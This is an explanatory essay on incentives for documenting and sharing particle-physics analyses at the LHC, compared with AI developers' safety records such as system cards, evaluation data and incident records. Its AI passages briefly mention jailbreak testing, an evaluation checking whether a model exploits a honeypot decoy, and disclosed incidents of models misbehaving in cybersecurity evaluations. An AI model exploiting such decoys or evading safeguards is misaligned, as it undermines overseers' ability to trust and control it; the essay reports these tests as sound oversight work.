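# Incentives to share and preserve data: particle physics and the safety records of AI developers

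## What physicists and AI developers hold that others need

High energy physics, or particle physics, is the study of elementary particles. Large collaborations do most of the research at a few shared accelerators. The largest is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva. The data are expensive to collect, and often nobody will collect them again. Since 2009, a group of particle physicists has tried to get colleagues to document their work, keep it usable and, where possible, share it. The group has had some successes, but *Data Preservation in High Energy Physics* (Arbey, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the heritage of the field's complex experiments "is in general lost".

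Companies that develop AI models hold records that outsiders need to judge how safe the models are. These include descriptions of the tests a model went through, the raw results, and accounts of what went wrong once people used it. The companies publish some of these records and keep the rest private. Physicists have tried rewards, rules and better software to get one another to share and preserve data. The question connecting the two fields is which of these would also work on companies, which have to consider competitors and legal risk.

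### LHC collaborations

The four main LHC collaborations, ATLAS, CMS, LHCb and ALICE, each run one detector. CMS has over 6,000 members from 286 institutes in around 60 countries. ATLAS has 248 institutes in 40 countries (ATLAS Collaboration, 2025).

The CMS Collaboration describes itself as a consortium of academic institutions. It is not a company or a department of CERN. Its institutes commit to its constitution through memoranda that their funding agencies sign. Full member institutes vote on major decisions, and members may pursue whatever physics they like with the data. ATLAS works in much the same way. *How do Large Collaborations Work?* (Nordberg, 2022) describes the ATLAS memorandum as a non-binding, best-effort agreement. Management "can't dictate", and a spokesperson, rather than a chief executive, leads the collaboration.

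In *Designing for Reproducibility*, Feger, Dallmeier-Tiessen and colleagues (2019) quote one such spokesperson, who said that industry can fire people who refuse to carry out their tasks, but "physicists are often employed by universities, not by us". So the leaders of CMS would have to persuade a doctoral student in another country to spend a month writing up how her code works. They do have some leverage through the internal review of papers. According to the CMS Collaboration's account of how a paper comes about, no paper leaves CMS until a review committee, typically of three people, has given its opinion on the analysis and the whole collaboration has had the chance to comment on the draft. In principle the reviewers could hold up a paper until the records behind it are in order.

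### From collisions to a published plot

In particle physics, an analysis is the chain of data selection, code, simulation and statistics that leads from recorded collisions to one published result. One example is the discovery of the Higgs boson. The CMS Collaboration's *Observation of a new boson at a mass of 125 GeV* (2012) combined searches for five ways the particle can decay. The simplest search looked for pairs of photons.

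CERN designed the LHC to produce more than a billion proton collisions a second, according to *12 steps*, CERN's lay account of how discoveries are made. That is far too many to store, so a filter called the trigger immediately selects which to keep. In the CMS detector, fast electronics make a first selection within four millionths of a second and pass on up to 100,000 events a second. A farm of processors then cuts these to about 500 a second, and the rest are permanently discarded.

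The remaining data are electrical signals, which reconstruction software turns into particles with energies and directions. A photon shows up as a burst of energy in some of the detector's 75,848 lead tungstate crystals. To work out how much energy a signal represents, the physicists calibrate against the Z boson, whose mass is already known. When a Z boson decays into two electrons, they leave bursts similar to a photon's, and their measured energies must give the known Z mass. For the 2012 collisions the team had only preliminary calibration constants. Anyone who reprocessed the same signals with better constants would get slightly different energies, so a later reader needs to know which set the team used.

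The team then selected events with two good photon candidates. The stronger photon's momentum across the beam had to be more than a third of the pair's mass, and the weaker's more than a quarter. The team trained a boosted decision tree, a kind of machine-learning classifier, to score how much each event resembled a signal, and discarded the group of events with the worst ratio of signal to background. To model the signal, it used simulated Higgs decays run through a software model of the detector. It fixed all these choices before looking at the region where the signal might be, so that nobody could tune the selection towards a discovery.

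For each surviving pair, the mass of a possible parent particle follows from the photon energies E₁ and E₂ and the angle θ between them:

m = √(2E₁E₂(1 − cos θ))

A histogram of these masses shows a small bump near 125 GeV (a proton is about 1 GeV) on a smooth slope produced by ordinary processes that also make two photons. The photon pairs alone gave an excess of 4.1 standard deviations over the background. All five searches together gave 5.0, the level at which physicists claim a discovery. CERN puts the chance of a background fluke that large at about 3 in 10 million.

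A reader of the paper gets the plot and several pages of careful prose about how it came about. The reader does not get:

- the code that selected and fitted the events, or the trained classifier;
- the calibration constants, or a full account of how often the detector misses or mismeasures a photon;
- the simulated events;
- the statistical model, meaning the complete formula that connects the observed counts to the physics and to every source of uncertainty.

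*Reinterpretation and preservation of data and analyses in HEP* (Butterworth, Kraml and colleagues, 2025) calls for collaborations to preserve and publish all of these, along with the recorded events themselves. The main reason is so that others can reuse them. A theorist with a new idea about particles would like to test it against collisions already recorded, but the collaboration's published paper covers only the theories its authors had in mind.

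A physics paper leaves out much of the statistical model behind its results. The CMS Collaboration compares a published value and its uncertainty to "the title in a book". The model behind the combined Higgs searches has nearly 700 parameters, only a few of which describe the physics the searches were meant to measure. CMS released it as the *CMS Higgs boson observation statistical model* (2024), twelve years after the paper. Anyone can now run it with the collaboration's own software and get a significance of about 4.9 standard deviations in under two minutes. The files take up 3 megabytes, so storage space does not explain the delay.

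### Preserving and publishing

Preserving an analysis means keeping its data, software and know-how usable over time, which can be done without showing them to outsiders. Publishing it lets outsiders see it but doesn't ensure that anyone keeps it working. Arbey and colleagues, writing for DPHEP, the international collaboration on data preservation in the field, warn that people often mention preserved data and open data together but "should not" confuse them. They also use "data" broadly to include software, documentation and calibration databases as well as detector files, because the files are of little use without the rest.

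CERN Analysis Preservation (CAP) lets LHC physicists describe and store their analyses for their own collaboration without publishing them. ATLAS members, for example, cannot see a CMS record. CERN Courier's *Open science* (2019) calls CAP "closed" and the CERN Open Data portal "open". On the open portal, the collaborations release some levels of their data to anyone after an embargo, a fixed period of exclusive use.

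Publication without preservation is the more worrying case, because the published paper looks like a success even when nobody can rerun the analysis. Doctoral students and postdocs do most of the work and then move on. Butterworth and colleagues write that afterwards even the collaboration often cannot reproduce the result with high fidelity. ATLAS and CMS have already lost the ability to reproduce several of their searches from the LHC's first two running periods. The problem may well get worse soon, because the LHC stopped taking data in 2026 and the CMS Collaboration expects collisions from its upgraded successor only from 2030. By then, many of the people who remember how today's analyses work will have left.

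### Three kinds of AI safety record

An AI company can similarly publish a test score and delete the transcripts behind it, or keep every transcript and publish nothing. Three kinds of records, here called safety-relevant artefacts, are most useful to outsiders judging an AI system's risks.

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model, covering its tests, risks and safeguards. "Model card" is the older term, often used for a shorter document. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, is more than 70 pages long. It covers jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards), hallucinations, and how well people can monitor what the model is doing. It also includes sections on tests by outside bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. System cards now appear at short intervals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) followed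 on 7 October, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

People outside the companies read these cards. Four days after the November card was released, Mowshowitz (2026) went through it section by section for newsletter readers in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Free Systems' *Model Cards* project turns the documents into trading cards so that people can compare what different developers disclose and look for gaps. A business choosing a model, or an official deciding whether a new one needs attention, could use the cards in the same way.

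Evaluation data are the test items, scoring code, scores and transcripts behind the results in a card. A score summarizes the transcripts roughly as the two-photon plot summarizes the recorded events. One test in the Astra card checks whether the model exploits a honeypot, a decoy it should leave alone, while it works on difficult problems from ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation. A researcher with the problems, the scoring code and the transcripts could check whether the model did leave the decoy alone or the scoring missed something. She could also run the same test on a competitor's model. With only the score, she has to trust OpenAI's result.

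An incident record is an account of a harmful or unintended event involving an AI system, with the logs that support it. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) describes a report that Anthropic published in September 2026 on misuse it had disrupted. One case was a domestic surveillance system that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Governments, security teams and other developers can use such accounts to recognise and stop similar operations. Without the logs, outsiders cannot check an account, which limits how far they can rely on it.

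Incident records can also change what goes into a card. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour to "low", up from "very low". It cited greater uncertainty after recent incident disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The rating might have stayed at "very low" if those incidents had not been recorded.

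Allison-Hope and Wallace point out that investors look to AI developers' disclosures for information about financial risk, governments for grounds to make and enforce policy, civil society groups for evidence of effects on people, and AI researchers for help with safety work. Both have ties to Partnership on AI, an organisation that drafts disclosure recommendations. They doubt that one document can serve everyone, which seems right, since a benchmark score that is useful to a researcher may mean little to a pension fund.

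### What a contributor gains and loses

Whether any of these records reaches an outsider depends on somebody deciding to do the work and accept the consequences. A rough way to set out that decision is to suppose that a contributor shares a record when

own later use + credit + avoided sanctions > effort cost + exposure cost

Contributors benefit from keeping a record in good order when they need it again later, for example because their code still runs after a year. They can also earn credit in the form of citations, reputation and trust, and avoid penalties by complying with a rule or a law. However, documenting, cleaning and maintaining the record takes time and money. Contributors may also be harmed by letting others see it, for instance if they lose a competitive lead or are sued.

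The inequality is a way to organise evidence, not a finding. Nobody has measured its five terms in a common unit, and people do not decide by adding them up. It still helps show which term a remedy is meant to change. Software that fills in half a form reduces effort, an embargo reduces exposure, and a reporting law adds a sanction for not reporting.

The person who would have to share a record doesn't receive the benefit it brings to outsiders. If a theorist could get a new result from an old CMS search, the student who would have to document that search would gain only whatever credit came back to her. A record can therefore stay on somebody's laptop even when its value to the world far exceeds the effort of sharing it.

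Incentives to share data depend on who the contributor is. A physicist does the work personally but gets little credit, because results appear under the name of the whole collaboration (Wells 2024, *Large Collaborative international scientific endeavours and open science*). A physicist whose contract ends next year will also have little later use for a well-organized archive. But sharing seldom exposes physicists to anything worse than a rival publishing first or a colleague finding a mistake.

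Preservation should be easier at an AI company than at CMS, because the company can tell its staff to keep records and dismiss those who refuse, which a CMS spokesperson cannot do. But the staff do not own the records they keep. An engineer who releases a set of transcripts without permission, because she thinks the public ought to see them, may gain some reputation and lose her job.

Producing a card probably takes the company little effort compared with training the model. Exposure is a more serious concern, because a detailed evaluation may show competitors how a system works and an honest incident record may help a plaintiff. Even a private record carries some of this risk, because a court can order the company to hand it over. But the company may also gain the trust of customers and regulators, and it may need the record for its own risk assessments. The benefits can easily outweigh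 the drawbacks for the engineer but not for the company, or the reverse, and in that case the company decides.

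## Why physicists leave their analyses undocumented

When the PARSE.Insight project surveyed more than a thousand particle physicists, around 70% called preserving data "very important" or even "crucial", as the study group that later became DPHEP reported in 2009. The group's *Status Report of the DPHEP Study Group* (2012) added that 44% of experimentalists and 54% of theorists thought access to data from past experiments could have improved their own results. Yet collaborations at the time typically kept the ability to analyse their data for only five to ten years after an experiment stopped running, and in most cases the raw data then disappeared.

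In the survey, 45% of respondents were "very" or "gravely" concerned that reuse of old data would lead to more incorrect results. That concern could explain why physicists don't want to give data to strangers, but it can't explain why they leave no usable notes for colleagues in their own collaboration, who have the same training and will have their names on the same papers.

### Twelve interviews at CERN

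Feger and colleagues published the best evidence on this in 2019, from interviews with 12 physicists who analyse LHC data: eight from CMS, three from LHCb and one from ATLAS. Half were doctoral students or postdocs. Two were conveners, who run a working group and track all its analyses.

The interviews lasted 46 minutes on average. The physicists first answered questions about how they stored, shared and looked for analyses. They then saw a demonstration of CAP, CERN's preservation service, which was still a prototype. Analysts enter their datasets, code and workflow in a form specific to their collaboration, and CAP fills in what it can from the collaboration's databases. The interviewees had to imagine CAP as a working service and describe what they would search for in it. In two exercises on paper, they designed search filters for a catalogue of analyses and drew how one analysis can depend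 on another.

The team then tagged passages in the transcripts by topic, sorted the tags into 34 groups and merged these into 22. The six resulting themes were motivation, communication, uncertainty, collaboration, automation and scalability. As a check, a co-author and an outside scientist separately coded the longest interview. The team sent a late draft of the paper to all 12 physicists, and the eight who replied approved of it.

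Twelve interviewees can tell us what reasons physicists have, but not how common each reason is. One convener, from CMS, thought the shortage of ATLAS physicists mattered little because the two experiments have similar goals, designs and numbers of scientists. That sounds right for ATLAS, but nobody from ALICE took part. A bigger worry is that two of the four authors worked at CERN and the study was closely tied to CAP, so interviewees may well have been polite about a prototype in front of people with a stake in it. Their complaints are therefore probably more reliable than their praise, and what they said about how they would use the finished service was a prediction.

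### A slow job that earns little

Five of the 12 worried about whether their colleagues would contribute to a preservation service. One said that people would want to use the information in it, but that getting them to supply any was "the most difficult task". Four named missing incentives as the core of the problem. Documenting an analysis takes a lot of time and brings no immediate benefit to the person who does it. Feger and colleagues accept that a full description adds significantly to a physicist's workload, even when CAP fills in part of the form.

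The CMS convener had considered the usual answer, which is that well-documented work attracts more citations. He called this "a mild incentive" and said it was more motivating to start a new analysis. It is easy to see why. Suppose a postdoc has a year left on her contract. She can spend two months of it making her last analysis usable by others, or put those months into a new one that may give her a result to present when she applies for jobs. Any extra citations to the old paper go to a collaboration of thousands. (Feger and colleagues later tried points and badges as a substitute reward.)

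Researchers in other fields describe the same trade-off. For *What helps and hinders reproducible research?*, Kozula, DeVito and colleagues (2026) interviewed 60 researchers at institutions in the European Union and the United Kingdom, in fields from engineering to the humanities. Interviewees said that employers don't reward the work of making research reproducible, though they rarely dismissed reproducibility itself as unimportant. One natural scientist said that publishing a protocol made no difference to an employer, because "they just count the publications". Lack of time was raised by 28 of the 60. The real share may be higher, since the team invited 249 people and those who declined mostly said they were too busy.

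The timing of the work matters as well as the amount. One of the two CERN conveners expected that physicists would not take up preservation after finishing an analysis, or that only "five percent will do". By then the analyst has the paper, no longer needs her notes and has started to forget the details. According to the *Status Report of the DPHEP Collaboration* (2015), CAP's designers likewise meant it to capture information from the beginning of a research idea, while the analysis was still active.

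The five percent figure is one man's guess in an interview, and nobody has measured it directly. The closest published count I know of would make physicists look somewhat better than they are.

Butterworth and colleagues searched HEPData, the public repository for the numbers behind particle physics papers, in March 2025. They found 479 LHC records with public code that reproduces the logic of the analysis, just over 22% of all LHC records there. But many LHC papers have no HEPData record, and such code covers only part of what a full rerun needs. ATLAS reported in DPHEP's *Global Report 2026* that use of Reana and Recast, two systems for rerunning stored analyses, "remains limited". Given this evidence, the figure of five percent may be too low, but it isn't absurd.

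Fear of exposure played a small part in the CERN interviews. One doctoral student described the awkwardness of working on a topic that another group was about to publish, and no one reported anything much worse. People in other fields had more to fear. *Interactive Tools for Reproducible Science* (Feger, 2020) reports later interviews with 15 researchers and data managers, most of them outside physics. A biologist whose group worked with industry said that its partners would "kill us" if the group accidentally made their data public. A physics student said that some people hide their code because they think others will judge it for being messy.

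Collision data also contain no personal information. Feger and colleagues say their results apply mainly to data from experiments without human participants. Kozula and colleagues heard from medical researchers and social scientists who could not share records because of privacy law, and from engineers who had signed non-disclosure agreements. An AI developer's logs of conversations with users are more like those records than like LHC data.

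### Asking a colleague instead

Physicists share code with one another but mostly don't document it. Nine of the 12 physicists said they kept their work in repositories that their whole collaboration could open, and all 12 described a need for, or a benefit from, access to colleagues' code. Ten complained about missing documentation.

When an analysis is undocumented, physicists ask their colleagues about it. One LHCb physicist recalled that whenever he had used somebody else's code, he had received it by e-mail. A CMS student explained that to learn how something worked in 2009, you have to know a person who was on the project, then his friend, and then somebody that friend knows. She also described colleagues who could answer a question because they remembered a slide from a summer meeting two years earlier, which might never have been included in the paper.

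Asking colleagues works well enough for physicists who know the right people. Nine interviewees stressed the importance of knowing whom to ask. One admitted that shyness could get in the way, and another was sure that other groups had better ideas for a technique than his own group did, but the groups weren't talking to each other. Even a physicist who knows that an analysis exists may not find it, because the files could be in any of several people's personal accounts.

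The habit also causes mistakes. When a collaboration runs short of disk space, its managers ask the conveners which versions of the data they can delete. One convener with 30 or 40 analyses in his group has to e-mail everyone, and if somebody doesn't answer, he may approve deleting a dataset that an analysis still needs. The same convener described an analyst who was far into his work before anyone noticed that he was using an outdated number.

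Another physicist worried about omitting a simulated sample. Analysts have to simulate every ordinary process that could imitate the signal. If they leave one out, its events appear as an unexplained excess that looks like new physics. To check for omissions, he downloaded other groups' internal notes as PDFs and compared their tables of samples with his own.

Physicists still rely on asking colleagues, probably because it takes little effort on either side. Answering one person's question in five minutes is far less work than writing a document that covers every question anyone might ask later. But this only works while the colleague is available. One engineer in the study by Kozula and colleagues tried to get information from a paper's four authors. One was over 90 and had not replied, two had been thrown out of their institute, and the fourth was on parental leave.

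### Orphan analyses

Four of the CERN interviewees raised a problem that the questions had not directly covered. As the LHC produces more data, physicists can study more topics, but the number of physicists does not keep pace, so fewer work on each topic. Analyses also become more complex and take longer, while the typical contract, as the CMS convener pointed out, stays the same length. More analysts therefore leave before their analysis is finished, or soon afterwards.

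The convener called the result "orphan analyses", meaning analyses that nobody is responsible for any more. They were still a minority, but he expected them to become increasingly common and eventually cause a crisis. An LHCb physicist said that when someone leaves in the middle of an analysis, finishing it can take years because it may include a step that only that person could do.

A made-up example shows how quickly orphans can pile up. Suppose a collaboration publishes 100 analyses a year. Each depends on one person with a three-year contract, who needs two years to reach publication and leaves a year later. If five percent of these people document their work properly, then each year's publications include 95 analyses that nobody will be able to run once their authors have gone. The number of orphans after t years is

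100 × 0.95 × (t − 1)

which comes to 855 after ten years, out of 1,000 published. If half of the analysts documented their work, there would still be 450.

If analyses grow more complex and take three and a half years, the contract runs out six months before publication, and all 100 analyses need a new person to take over unfinished work. Waiting until the end to document an analysis no longer makes sense, because the person who knows how it works has already left.

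The problem is less severe in real collaborations, where several people usually work on an analysis, some of them have permanent jobs, and a patient successor can often work out what old code does. Most analyses will probably never be rerun, but the collaboration doesn't know in advance which ones it will need. If documenting an analysis takes a month and reconstructing an undocumented one takes a year, documenting all of them saves time overall if more than one in twelve is reused. Documenting all 95 analyses in the example would add almost eight person-years of work every year, and the time saved would go to other people rather than to the analysts who did that work.

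Some evidence supports the convener's worry. Besides the searches that ATLAS and CMS can no longer reproduce, DPHEP's 2023 review mentions a "large number of cases" in which knowledge of an analysis disappeared when researchers moved on. Even collaborations that want to preserve their analyses need someone to keep old software running. MINERvA, a neutrino experiment at Fermilab in the United States that took data until 2019, has publicly released its data and analysis software, but it has not preserved the software that simulates and processes events. In DPHEP's 2026 report, Richard Gran of MINERvA explains that moving this software to current versions of Linux would take more effort than the collaboration has available. As a result, nobody will be able to produce new simulated data for the experiment.

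AI may reduce the work of preserving an analysis. ATLAS reports that several groups have used AI agents to rebuild published analyses on open data. It hopes that an agent could reconstruct an analysis from the paper and check its results against the published ones, so that the original team would only have to check the code. If that took two days of a physicist's time instead of a month, the 95 analyses in the example would need less than one person-year. Agents could also make sense of a departed student's code much faster than her successor could. But they cannot recover a deleted calibration file, and an orphan analysis has no original team to check the code, so the approach is more likely to work for analyses whose authors are still there.

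### Rules and box-ticking

If physicists won't document their work voluntarily, their collaborations could require it. CAP's 2015 status report mentions that collaborations could do this by building the service into their approval of analyses, conference talks and publications.

The LHCb convener thought enforcement would backfire. An analyst who has to put her finished work into a system will enter whatever it accepts, and if it flags a problem, her attitude will be, as he put it, "I don't care". She could fill in every field by naming her datasets and linking to a folder of code that no longer runs, and the next student would still have to start again. He thought a service would "totally work" if it gave analysts some benefit of their own while they preserved their work.

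Feger and colleagues take up his argument and add two problems. A rule for a whole collaboration has to specify a common set of things to record, so it gives nobody a reason to preserve anything else. And a form built around typical analyses may discourage unusual ones. The convener liked templates because they stop people from forgetting things, but he said they make very complex work difficult.

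These physicists were predicting how their colleagues would treat a compulsory version of CAP, which they could not have seen. CAP was voluntary at the time of the interviews, and when Feger finished his thesis in 2020, no LHC collaboration had yet recognised it as a mandatory tool.

Feger's interviews in other fields partly support the forecast but also complicate it. A meteorologist described a policy at his institution that told researchers to make their work reproducible but mentioned no tools for doing so. "You read it and you say: 'Yes, I comply!'", he said, but in most cases people don't. He objected to the rule's vagueness rather than to compulsion. He thought a preservation tool with only a handful of users was useless, and that either it had to reach a critical mass or management had to impose it. His enthusiasm for data management may not be typical, because Feger recruited a third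 of this group through a conference on research repositories, and almost half of them managed data as part of their jobs.

Kozula and colleagues found the same split in a larger and more varied sample. A medical researcher said that funders' requirements feel "more like a tick box exercise than making a difference" when nobody follows them up. But interviewees generally welcomed clear and specific rules from journals. In one natural scientist's field, no good journal will accept a paper without the raw data. The same scientist said that journals that hire experts to check protocols and rerun analyses have hugely improved quality. An agricultural scientist said that journals would retract a paper if its authors refused to share their materials. A social scientist said that sharing "would never cross my mind if they didn't ask me".

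These are also opinions, and Kozula and colleagues did not test the quality of the files behind those papers. But the opinions suggest a narrower version of the convener's argument, which I find more convincing.

People are likely to treat a rule as box-ticking when nobody checks the result. They are less likely to do so when someone who can hold up their paper tries to run the code. LHC collaborations already have reviewers who can hold up a paper, but they would need reviewers with time to run the code, and conveners already describe the field as understaffed.

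Analysts at LHCb increasingly get the reduced datasets for their analyses from a central production system, which records the origin of each dataset when producing it. The number of samples the system makes per year has grown 17-fold since 2020. Analysts use it because they need the data, and it documents this part of the analysis without their having to write anything. Documenting the selection code and the later statistical analysis is still left to the analysts.

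## Rewards tried in physics: citations, badges and useful tools

Documenting an analysis mostly helps other people, so an obvious way to encourage it is to reward the people who do it. One reward is credit. A paper that outsiders can reuse may attract more citations, and points or badges may make the work visible to colleagues. Another is better software, which can make a well-documented analysis more useful to its own author and reduce the effort of documenting it.

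### Citations for reusable papers

A theorist who can apply an experiment's event selection to her own simulated collisions can test a new theory against existing data, and she cites the experiment's paper when she publishes. If she has to guess how the selection worked, she may well use a different paper.

She needs the analysis logic, meaning the rules that decide which events count and how to sort them. A short program can express these rules without the collaboration's full software. Public tools such as Rivet, CheckMATE and MadAnalysis 5 include collections of these programs.

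Butterworth and colleagues, writing for a group called the LHC Reinterpretation Forum, compared the citations of ATLAS and CMS papers on collisions at 13 TeV and above. For each year of publication they took the median number of citations per paper, leaving out self-citations. Papers whose logic was in a public tool had this advantage:

| | Published 2016–2022 | Published 2016–2024 |
|---|---|---|
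| All analyses | 22% more citations | 62% more |
| Searches for new physics | 40% more | 90% more |

Judging by these numbers, citations look like more than the "mild incentive" that a CMS convener saw in them. But some of the gap is probably due to selection. Theorists developed several of these tools, and a theorist with time to reimplement one search will pick one that already interests her and her colleagues. That search would have collected more citations anyway. Physicists who document their work carefully may also write better papers.

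The jump between the two columns is also suspicious, because adding two more years of papers almost triples the advantage. If the overall figure gives each year equal weight, the papers from 2023 and 2024 with public logic must have had about three times the citations of the comparison group. Young papers have few citations, so a difference of two or three can produce that ratio. And if a paper from 2024 was already in a public tool by the March 2025 count, somebody must have wanted it straight away. The 22% is therefore the safer figure, and the true effect of sharing may be smaller still. A fairer test would follow the same papers before and after their logic appeared in a public tool.

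Even a real gain in citations does little for the person who did the work, because the whole collaboration shares it. If a CMS paper gets 10 citations a year, a 22% increase adds about two. When two CMS postdocs apply for the same job, both list the paper, so the extra citations give no advantage to the one who spent a month making it reusable.

In *Data and Analysis Preservation, Recasting, and Reinterpretation*, Bailey, Bierlich and colleagues (2022) partly attribute missing material to a lack of time and recognition. They mention the RAMP seminar series ("Reinterpretation: Auxiliary Material Presentation"), which aims to make the work of providing such material more visible, but they doubt the series will be enough to change the culture.

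### Points and leaderboards

A preservation service could give credit more precisely than a citation does, because it records who documented what. In *Gamification in Science*, Feger, Dallmeier-Tiessen and colleagues (2019) built two clickable mock-ups of CAP, CERN's preservation service, and tried them out with 10 physicists (six from CMS, three from LHCb and one from ATLAS). One had points, badges and leaderboards that ranked both contributors and analyses. The other had a more sober design, with a front page that showed a stream of recent activity, the share of analyses the whole collaboration had documented, and a common goal.

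Each physicist explored both versions and rated them on a scale from 1 to 7. The average scores were:

| | Points and leaderboards | Statistics and activity |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 5.0 | 5.42 |
| Enjoyment | 5.95 | 6.18 |
| Suitability for a preservation service | 5.3 | 6.2 |
| Persuasiveness ("would influence me to document my analyses") | 6.0 | 6.1 |

So the physicists thought leaderboards suited the job less well, but expected them to work about equally well.

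The ratings depended heavily on which version people saw first. The five who saw the points version first gave it 6.4 for suitability and 6.8 for persuasiveness, while the five who saw it second gave it 4.2 and 5.2. Feger and colleagues think people became more critical of the game elements once they had seen the sober version.

The gap could also reflect seniority instead of order. The list of participants shows that all five who started with the points version were senior physicists from CMS, while four of the other five were doctoral students or postdocs. If seniority explains the gap, points appeal least to the junior people who do most of the work on an analysis. With five people each, the groups are too small to show which explanation is right.

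Six of the 10 thought that recognition on the service could help their careers, and four wanted to mention their scores in job applications. Because the scores might count for something, all 10 worried that they might be unfair. One team member might collect the points for everyone's work by doing all the documenting, or just by pressing the submit button. A doctoral student pointed out that a poor analysis could be 100% documented while one published in *Nature* reached only 60%. An LHCb postdoc objected to rewards for unbroken streaks of activity because they would encourage people to work outside their normal hours.

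Five physicists warned about unhealthy competition. A CMS convener imagined his two doctoral students in first and second place and saw "a potential for a toxic situation". They were much happier with credit for teams. Comparing one analysis with another seemed fine to them, but ranking the people within an analysis did not. (Public rankings of AI companies by transparency also give credit to a whole organisation.)

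One CMS physicist suggested a more practical reward: exchanging points on CAP for credit towards the service work that members owe the collaboration. This would reward people with credit their collaboration already uses, without a leaderboard. STAR and PHENIX, two heavy-ion experiments in the United States, have done something similar. Bailey and colleagues report that in 2020–22 members of both experiments could copy older published results into HEPData as a form of experimental shift.

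We can't tell from these scores what physicists would do, because the mock-ups could not store an analysis. The "persuasiveness" scores are people's predictions about themselves, made after a session of roughly half an hour in a study run partly from CERN. The same 10 people also rated the statement that they were willing to document and share their analyses. The average was 1.8 on a scale from −2 to 2, but there would be little need for a reward if such answers predicted behaviour.

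### Badges

Feger, Woźniak and colleagues (*Tailored Science Badges*, 2021) built six badges into a working version of CAP and asked 11 physicists to try it. The nine who were likely to preserve analyses themselves also rated how committed they would be to earning each badge.

| Badge | How an analysis earns it | Suitability (out of 7) | Commitment (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable | It runs on REANA, CERN's service for rerunning analyses | 6.3 | 4.0 |
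| Thorough | Its authors fill in more than 90% of the fields | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| Educational | Colleagues vote for it | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Innovative | Colleagues vote for it | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Fundamental | Colleagues often copy it as a starting point | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| Popular | Many colleagues view it | 4.1 | 2.5 |

The physicists preferred the two badges that they could earn by their own efforts, but one of these, the "thorough" badge, is easy to cheat. A senior manager from LHCb said it would encourage people to "add some meaningless words everywhere". The reward would cause the same box-ticking that another LHCb physicist expected from a compulsory service.

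The "reusable" badge is harder to fake because the analysis has to run, but very few analyses could qualify. A CMS convener wanted badges for smaller steps, such as making the code available or having code that compiles.

Feger and colleagues found no strong difference between the ratings of CAP with and without badges. Everyone saw the plain version first, so any novelty effect should have favoured the version with badges. Participants talked less about motivation than about using the badges to find good analyses among hundreds, which benefits readers rather than the researchers who share their work. An ATLAS postdoc also wanted badges for talks, because a talk has one named speaker while a paper has a thousand authors.

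The best evidence that badges change behaviour comes from psychology. In January 2014 the journal *Psychological Science* began printing a badge at the top of a paper if its authors had put their data in an open repository. Kidwell, Lazarević and colleagues examined 2,478 articles from this journal and four others that had no badges (*Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices*, 2016). The share of *Psychological Science* articles reporting open data rose from 2.5% before the change to an average of 22.8% afterwards, reaching 39.4% in the first half of 2015. In the other four journals, the share fell from 3.3% to 2.1%.

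The researchers also opened the files. They found data at the stated location for all 46 articles with a data badge, and 82.6% of these datasets looked complete. Another 18 articles in the same journal reported data at a website or repository but had no badge, and only 38.9% of those datasets were complete. The difference may be because the editors asked for evidence before awarding a badge.

Complete data do not guarantee that a result can be reproduced. The review *Incentivising research data sharing* describes a later attempt to reproduce the numbers in 25 articles with data badges from the same journal. The researchers succeeded for nine articles without help and for six more with the authors' help. They could not fully reproduce the numbers in seven even with that help, and for the other three, the authors did not respond.

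The psychologists were not assigned to journals at random, so those who liked sharing may have chosen *Psychological Science* because of its new policy. Something else may also have changed at the same time. Rowhani-Farid, Aldcroft and Barnett therefore ran a randomised trial at a medical journal, reported in *Did awarding badges increase data sharing in BMJ Open?* (2020). The trial began with 160 papers under review. The researchers e-mailed each paper's authors about data sharing and offered a badge to half of them. After exclusions, mostly of papers that the journal rejected, data were shared for two of 57 papers in the badge group and two of 54 in the control group.

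If the badge had worked as well as it did in psychology in early 2015, about 22 of the 57 would have shared. The trial is good evidence against an effect of that size but much weaker evidence against a modest one, because the team had planned for 171 papers per group and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.1 to 9.0. Rowhani-Farid and colleagues also cite two less encouraging observational results. The rise at *Psychological Science* stopped in 2016, and badges at the journal *Biostatistics* were associated with an increase of only 7.6% in data sharing and none in code sharing.

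Medical researchers often have to protect patients' confidentiality and LHC physicists do not, so psychologists are the better comparison in that respect. Neither group is a good comparison for the effort involved. A psychologist's dataset may be a single table that takes an afternoon to clean up, whereas documenting an LHC analysis can take weeks. A small reward such as a badge can persuade researchers to share their data when the effort is small, but it is unlikely to justify a month of a postdoc's time.

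### Tools that repay the author

CAP's templates and automatic entries already reduce the effort, but in 2021 the designers of its badges still called motivation a major concern. Reducing the effort doesn't help much if people get no reward for the work that remains.

One possible reward for documenting an analysis is a dependency warning. An analyst would list in CAP the datasets and code that her analysis uses. If a colleague found and marked a fault in one of those datasets, the service would notify everyone who had listed it. In the 2019 interviews, physicists said it was hard or impossible to reach all the affected analysts by e-mail. An analyst who had not documented her dependencies would get no warning, so this reward, unlike citations, would go only to people who had done the work.

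The service's main weakness is that its warnings depend on other people using it, so it is least useful at the start, when it most needs to attract users. If 5% of analysts use it and all analysts are equally likely to discover a given fault, there is a one in 20 chance that the discoverer uses it. The chance rises to one in two if half of analysts use it.

An analyst benefits from using REANA whatever her colleagues do. She puts her code into a container, a package that also holds the exact versions of all the software it needs. She then lists the steps of the analysis in order, such as selecting events, filling histograms and fitting them, and REANA runs them on remote computers. If the collaboration issues a new calibration, she changes one input and reruns the whole analysis.

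Without a central service, many analysts would spend time setting up their own software and competing for computing time. Some use their institute's servers because the queues are shorter, then have to start again when they move to another institute. Feger and colleagues saw rerunning analyses on a central service as a strong incentive to keep documentation up to date, since the documented steps have to be correct for the analysis to run. Representatives of the LHC collaborations responded very positively when developers first showed them an analysis being transferred from CAP to REANA and running there.

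REANA can also run an analysis that is still in progress, so researchers do not have to come back to it after publication. CERN Courier describes the philosophy as automating an analysis from the start. Using REANA does not force researchers to share anything before they choose to.

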